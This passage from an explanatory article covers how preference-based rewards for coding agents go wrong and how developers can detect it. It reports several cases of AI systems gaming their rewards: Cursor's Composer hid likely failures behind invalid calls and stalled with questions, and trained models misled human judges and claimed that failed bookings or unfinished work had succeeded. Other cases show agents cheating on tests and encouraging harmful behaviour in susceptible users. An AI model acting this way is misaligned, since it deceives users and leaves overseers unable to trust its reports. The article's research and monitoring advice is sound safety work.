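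Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. But the students rated the improvement in their program higher after using the corrective chatbot, which is a reason to ask users about the code separately from questions about the assistant.

With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in ratings. Bo and colleagues also made the contrast between the chatbots stronger than it might be in a real product, and encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more to agree with. The result shows that users may fail to penalise bad agreement, but not that they reward it.

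### Order, speed, names and looks

Order bias is the easiest to deal with. If 60% of people choose the upper of two equally good completions, a model that always appears on top will win 60% of the time. If the order is random, as in Copilot Arena, each model wins 50% of the time and the bias only adds noise. Developers can also balance the order for a model judge by asking it twice, with the order reversed the second time. This matters a great deal for some models, such as Qwen3-8B, which almost never chose the same program when the order was swapped in one of Mokhova and colleagues' tests.

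People favour faster responses in some settings and slower ones in others. Fast models did well in Cognition's Arena Mode, where users could vote before the slower agent had finished. In Copilot Arena, Chi and colleagues found that users were less likely to accept either completion after a longer wait. But Scale AI's chat users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, even after adjustment for length and formatting, and the company suggests that they associated the wait with deeper thought. These effects are not a problem for a company that wants to know which product people enjoy using, but one that wants to train an agent to write better code should measure speed separately.

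There is little evidence on brand bias because the arenas hide the models' names until people have voted. This protects the votes from the bias, but it also means they can't be used to measure it. Star ratings in a company's own product lack this protection because users know whose product they are rating.

LMArena checks whether changes to Code Arena's own interface alter how people vote, but its announcement doesn't report how much an app's looks affect judgments of whether the app works. Researchers could measure this by giving two groups the same app with different styling and asking each which functions were broken.

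### Who casts the votes

A set of votes can be biased even if every voter judges well, because some people vote more than others. In the PULSE study, for instance, rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones.

Counting every comparison equally gives heavy users more influence over the result. Suppose ten heavy users each make 100 comparisons and choose agent X 70% of the time, while 500 light users make one comparison each and choose X 40% of the time. Agent X wins 900 of the 1,500 comparisons, or 60%. If every user counts equally, its share is 41%. Weighting users equally removes this bias but adds noise, because one comparison by a light user then counts as much as 100 by a heavy user.

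This isn't a problem everywhere. On Scale AI's platform, people who had made fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of the total. But a ranking can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) shows that removing a very small fraction of Chatbot Arena votes, chosen for their influence on a Bradley-Terry ranking, was enough to change the order of the top models, so a small group of unusual voters could decide a close contest.

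### Biases of model judges

Companies that use models to label runs get different biases. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested model judges on programs with superficial changes that did not affect what the code did. Longer variable names made the judges more likely to call a program correct, and a claim of authority could make them accept code they had previously recognised as wrong.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) asked model judges to choose between a correct program and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Without tools, they chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so noise can't explain the result. The judges may have favoured code written in a style like their own, a bias that hiding the author's name doesn't prevent. When the judges could run the code, one judge's accuracy rose from 31%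 to 71%.

### Adjusting for style

If a company can measure a feature of style, it can estimate how much that feature affects votes and subtract the effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method for Chatbot Arena. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B) + w × S)))

S is the difference in style between the two answers, and w is the weight that voters give it. For length, the difference is:

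S = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens as very different. LMSYS also added terms for headings, lists and bold text, each with its own weight. The same models are compared many times with answers of varying length, so LMSYS could estimate the models' strengths and the style weights together. Setting S to zero then compares the models without the effect of style.

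Length had by far the largest weight on the rescaled differences, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Without the length term, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. These results are for chat in 2024, so the weights and rankings should not be applied to coding agents today.

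The email example shows when style can reverse a preference. In the earlier calculation, run B's hidden score was 1.1 higher than run A's. Suppose this gap reflects content alone, and run A's report is 600 polished words while run B's is 200 plain ones. Then, without rescaling, S = (600 − 200)/(600 + 200) = 0.5.

| Style weight w | Run A's total lead | Chance that a judge chooses run A |
|---|---|---|
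| 0 | −1.1 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 2.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60% |

The preference flips when w exceeds the content gap divided by the style difference, here 1.1/0.5 = 2.2. A judge who doesn't know that a restart wipes run A's flag will see a smaller content gap. If that judge thinks run B is better by only 0.1, w = 0.2 is enough to cancel B's lead. Style therefore has the most influence when judges can't see what is wrong with the code.

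### What the adjustment can't remove

Setting S to zero removes the estimated effect of polish, but the judge still doesn't know about the restarts and still sees a gap of 0.1. The method also adjusts only for features that someone chose to measure. Arena later added emoji and tone, but a false claim that sounds plausible has no obvious feature to count. If coding users prefer short explanations and other chat users prefer long ones, a single weight for length would also fit neither group.

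Good style can also be a real merit, which is a harder problem. Run B's report needs an extra sentence to say that one test unrelated to emails fails. That sentence makes the report longer and more useful, but the adjustment can't distinguish it from padding. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for example when an answer includes its reasoning, and that its analysis doesn't account for this.

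An experiment could distinguish clear writing from polish. Researchers would give developers either a short or a long report on the same run, then ask what the agent had changed and what still needed attention. If readers of the long report answered more accurately, developers' preference for it would be at least partly justified.

### The goblin metaphors

A reward can also create an unwanted stylistic habit, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not look alarming at the time, but a bigger one followed with GPT-5.4.

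Most of the goblins came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, which makes the word about 78 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. The company compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the audited datasets the reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. (This figure gives the share of datasets in which the reward leaned that way, not how strongly it leaned.)

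The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the habit more common and some of the model's outputs then became examples for further training. The examples for GPT-5.5 often included "goblin" and "gremlin", and OpenAI also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were among the model's tics.

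OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees testing that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

This case shows that a reward for style can favour an incidental feature, and that training can carry the habit into settings where the reward never applied, including a coding agent. It isn't evidence that people voted for responses that mention goblins, because OpenAI doesn't say that the reward came from human votes. People comparing two runs could easily miss such a habit, since a single mention is harmless and the repetition becomes obvious only across many responses.

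### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, a reward that did come from users had contributed to a more serious problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

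The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company didn't report testing the thumbs reward on its own, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

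Before the launch, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it probably shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check. In that case, a larger test would only have made the company more confident. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy at the time and promised to add one.

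### Coding agents that keep complying

A coding agent's edits can also be sycophantic. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Codex and Claude Code, using five models. A simulated novice asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor a program (restructure its code without changing what it does), but never said what to change or why. The 60 Java programs were already in good shape, and most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn.

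The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 smallest programs, GPT-5.4 never stopped editing within the ten turns, and on average it changed about 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three turns on average, but often started editing again when the user repeated the request.

Jiang and colleagues also report that on the ten larger programs, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it claimed that no change was needed. This figure is uncertain because they identified the claims with a keyword search. Across the whole study, 28% of the turns it flagged contained edits. They count such turns as search errors when they assess the search, but as contradictions by the agent when they calculate the 71.7% figure.

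Some of this editing may also not be sycophancy. An agent that refactors when told to is following instructions, and some developers would resent a refusal. The researchers designed the simulated user to be demanding, and no real users rated the runs. The study therefore doesn't show that people reward needless edits, or that training on preferences caused them. To test whether training caused them, researchers would have to send the same requests to a model before and after preference training.

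## How a trained agent can game the signal

Training can turn a bias that sways only a few judgments in a hundred into a habit in the agent. A run can score highly either because it is good or because the reward overrates it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve what the reward's designers wanted to measure. It doesn't require an intention to cheat, because if an agent sometimes produces overrated work by accident, training will make such work more common.

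### How selection magnifies errors

An attempt's measured score is its true value plus an error. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are independent and normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the value and 0.5 for the error. The error in a randomly chosen attempt then averages 0. But if developers pick the highest-scoring of 100 attempts, they favour attempts whose errors happened to be positive. The chosen attempt's score averages about 2.8, of which 2.2 is true value and 0.6 is error.

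In this example, choosing from more attempts keeps raising the true value, though more slowly than the score. The result is worse if the reward makes very large errors on a few runs. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs use a trick, each of these runs is worth −2 but scores 5, and the reward scores all other runs correctly.

| Attempts to choose from | Chance that the trick wins | Average score | Average true value |
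|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.81 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

A developer who saw only the scores would think the work was improving all the way down the table.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early, careful measurement of this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the true score followed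 a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have drifted from the original model's usual ones, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to 0 when d is 5. Gao and colleagues found the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

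The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may give the highest score to an absurdly long one. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

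Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, and correcting for answer length did not fix it. More data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would increase it by only about 22%. The paper also concludes that the amount developers let a model drift should grow only in proportion to that logarithm.

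All of these experiments used a model as the judge. The first and last measure how badly a reward model can misrepresent its judge's preferences, but they don't measure the judge's own mistakes about the work. The duplicate-email example involves a mistake by the judge, because a reward model that perfectly copied a judge who doesn't think about restarts would still overrate run A.

An agent trained on people's reactions can exploit such errors by keeping its failures out of the data, by avoiding work that might earn a penalty, or by making poor work look good. Cursor has described examples of the first two.

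### Escaping measurement

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A discarded run has no effect on training, which is roughly equivalent to a reward of 0. So when the chance of success is below 50%, an agent does better by making a broken call that gets the run discarded than by genuinely attempting the task.

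Jackson and colleagues don't explain how training could encourage runs it never used, but the likely mechanism is that negative rewards made genuine attempts at hard tasks less probable. The probabilities of all possible next steps must add up to one, so broken calls became more probable without ever earning a reward.

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call now earns −1, so the genuine attempt, at −0.6, is the better option.

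Any rule that drops failures more often than successes could create the same incentive. For example, Wang and colleagues give no survival label to segments without a traceable commit. That is reasonable for research, but an agent rewarded for code survival could raise its average by leaving doubtful code uncommitted. Developers can check for this problem by comparing the runs they discard with the ones they keep.

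### Avoiding blame

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written.

Some of this is desirable, as run B's question about the database shows. As with Tab, acting has a positive expected reward only when the chance of success exceeds l/(g + l), where g is the reward for success, l is the loss from failure and doing nothing earns 0. With g = l = 1, a question beats any edit that is less than 50% likely to succeed. A well-designed reward scores another question below an edit when the request is clear enough. For instance, a penalty of 0.4 for a needless question would lower the threshold from 50% to 30%.

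Composer's incentive never reversed. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function but don't say what it was. One possible cause is that a good edit earned no more than a question, perhaps because users tend to answer questions politely. In the threshold formula, g would then be 0 and the threshold would be l/l, or 100%, so a question would be expected to earn more than any edit that carried even a slight risk. Training would keep pushing the agent towards questions however many it already asked.

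Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate. It hasn't published the new reward. Penalising every question equally would be crude, because the agent might stop asking about the database too. Cursor couldn't detect this from the edit rate, since an agent can edit at a healthy rate and still ask about the wrong things.

### Persuading the judge

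An agent can also earn a reward by making bad work look good, which is how deceptive inflation arises in theory. The best-known experiment with human judges is from 2024, with models far weaker than today's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied question answering and programming. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

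For the programming part, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. They didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

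Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written by the model before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

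The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after the model was trained, although the programs were hardly more often correct. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so laziness doesn't explain the increase. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests, and these programs often passed every test the students wrote. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs, but with so few judges the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

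The experiment shows that training against a shallow check can produce work that gets past people who check in the same shallow way. A comparison model trained on all the tests wrote correct programs more often, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The programming reward did not come from preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what a learned preference model would have done.

### A challenge to the experiment

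Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found serious problems, mostly in the question-answering part, where the model had to answer questions about a long story. The training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions, the model could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

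The critics reran one of the two question-answering set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they tried the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy barely improved but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result may also have depended on the choice of model.

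The critics' case against the programming result is weaker. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they did not repeat the programming training or any of the human judgments. If the same limits applied to the model trained on all the tests, those limits can't fully explain why that model misled people less.

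According to the critics, Wen and colleagues' first author defended the missing story as realistic because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other help. The critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They dispute how far this experiment shows the incentive taking effect in ordinary training with paid judges. For coding agents, the experiment is best read as showing that such an effect is possible, not as a source of percentage estimates.

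### Hidden errors and susceptible users

An experiment with a simple agent is closer to the situation of a user who reads only the final report. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small chat models on positive and negative reactions from simulated users. (Carroll also criticised the previous experiment.) In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn negative feedback, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A coding agent could similarly claim that failing tests had passed if the user never opens the log.

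The same study found that a model can learn to treat susceptible users differently. In simulated therapy chats, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their described character and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. The experiment involved no real users or coding, but a coding agent also gets clues about its users, such as whether they ever ask about the code.

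### Reports that overstate success

More recently, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents commonly overstate what they have done by giving misleading reports about unfinished work. Agents that completed more of a task did not reliably stop overclaiming.

Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they summarise their coding work dishonestly. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 gives it a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates come from Anthropic's own evaluation, so they don't show how often users of either model receive a false report, but the gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem.

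It is less clear whether preference training causes overclaiming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a plausible mechanism, though this doesn't demonstrate that training did cause it. A judge may rate a report lower when the agent admits that work is unfinished than when it claims to have finished, and training then penalises the admission. A single reward for the whole run could have the same effect if the agent can earn it with a convincing report despite incomplete work.

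Other training can also make models less honest. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On MASK, a test of whether models lie, the rate of lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% for one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% for the other. So if an agent lies more after preference training, the human judgments may not be the cause. To find out, developers would have to train copies of one model with and without the preference reward, then compare each copy's reports with its logs.

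### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object if the model cheats, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

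This works only if users can see the harm. They will notice if a button does nothing, but they are much less likely to notice that run A's flag disappears when the program restarts.

Users also have to notice before their reaction becomes a reward, and run A's duplicate emails may appear days too late for that.

The complaint then has to reach the agent's record. A shop owner who hears about duplicate emails on Monday might blame the mail server, or fix the flag by hand and never mention it. Even an immediate complaint has no effect if the system discards the run, as Cursor's did when a tool call was invalid.

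Suppose an agent's reward is 1 if the user is satisfied and −1 if the user objects in time. An honest attempt that succeeds 70% of the time then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A shortcut that users catch with probability q averages 1 − 2q, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 30%. Training will therefore discourage shortcuts that users usually spot and encourage those they rarely spot.

Finally, someone at the company has to recognise the pattern, because even a thousand low rewards don't show what went wrong the way a bug report normally would. Cursor found Composer's excessive questions through its own monitoring, but it doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls.

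Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads "by definition" to a better model. That is true, but in both of Composer's exploits the reward did not capture what users wanted.

Cursor's argument is strongest for harm that users see within the feedback window and blame on the agent. Fresh reactions can also correct a reward that has gone wrong on unfamiliar work. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new judgments in k rounds, rather than once at the start, should raise the final true score by β × d × log k. Their calculation relies on simplifying assumptions that they didn't test. New judgments also can't correct faults that the new judges miss.

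### Watching how often things happen

Cursor caught the fall in Composer's editing by tracking a rate, and developers can do the same for questions, invalid calls, skipped tests and the length of reports. This takes little work and can reveal a change before anyone knows its cause. But someone has to choose which rates to track, and an average can hide a problem that affects few people. If an agent misled 2% of its users in half of their sessions, and all users were equally active, the overall rate of misleading sessions would be only 1%.

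Standard tests can miss the same problem. When Williams and colleagues trained a model with users of whom 2% were susceptible, its scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not change. They recommend inspecting outputs from the training conversations, because a general test may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had more trouble detecting this.

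### Measures the training doesn't reward

A held-out measure, such as an expert review that plays no part in the reward, is more useful if developers pick the runs at random, because the agent then can't affect which runs get checked. If 1% of runs contain a hidden fault, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run, though the reviewers still have to recognise the fault.

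A held-out measure becomes less trustworthy if developers use it to choose among many versions, because they then select for its errors too. Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 in a week. If it compared each version only with the one before, a drop of 0.3 points each time could pass as noise but add up to about 10 points over the week. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

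Automatic measures of code quality are poor substitutes for review once they are part of the reward. Jackson and colleagues mention that models can learn to split code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity score.

### Tests as a floor

Developers can require an agent's code to pass tests before a preference score counts for much, as in the combined reward that Shum and colleagues used. How well this protects against gaming depends on the tests. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which made wrong programs more convincing, while training on all the tests made programs better.

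Agents can also cheat on tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found commercial coding agents cheating, far more often when the instructions were ambiguous. Only 9 of its 154 problems were ambiguous, so the exact rates are uncertain, but real requests are often ambiguous.

How much an agent learns to cheat from training on tests can depend on how easy cheating is during training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, two models cheated 52% and 13% of the time after training on tasks deliberately made easy to cheat on, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after training on ordinary coding tasks. Developers who want tests to enforce a reliable minimum standard therefore need to make cheating difficult during training, for example by hiding the tests and preventing the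 agent from editing them.

A floor also doesn't help with anything the tests leave out, such as run A's restart problem.

### Waiting for the outcome

Delayed outcomes can reveal faults that the tests and the first judge missed. Code survival, as Wang and colleagues define it, stops at the merge, so a useful measure would have to continue past that point. It could record whether developers later rewrote the code or linked a bug report to it. Even then, someone would have to trace the duplicate emails back to run A's flag, and users who gave up on the product would leave no report.

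The delay also makes such outcomes a poor direct reward for a loop like Cursor's. A bug reported after a week comes from a version about 34 releases old, so the data is no longer on-policy. Developers can still use it to check the reward. If runs that earned high rewards cause as many bugs as runs that earned low ones, the reward isn't measuring reliability, and developers can retrain the reward model on the later outcomes.
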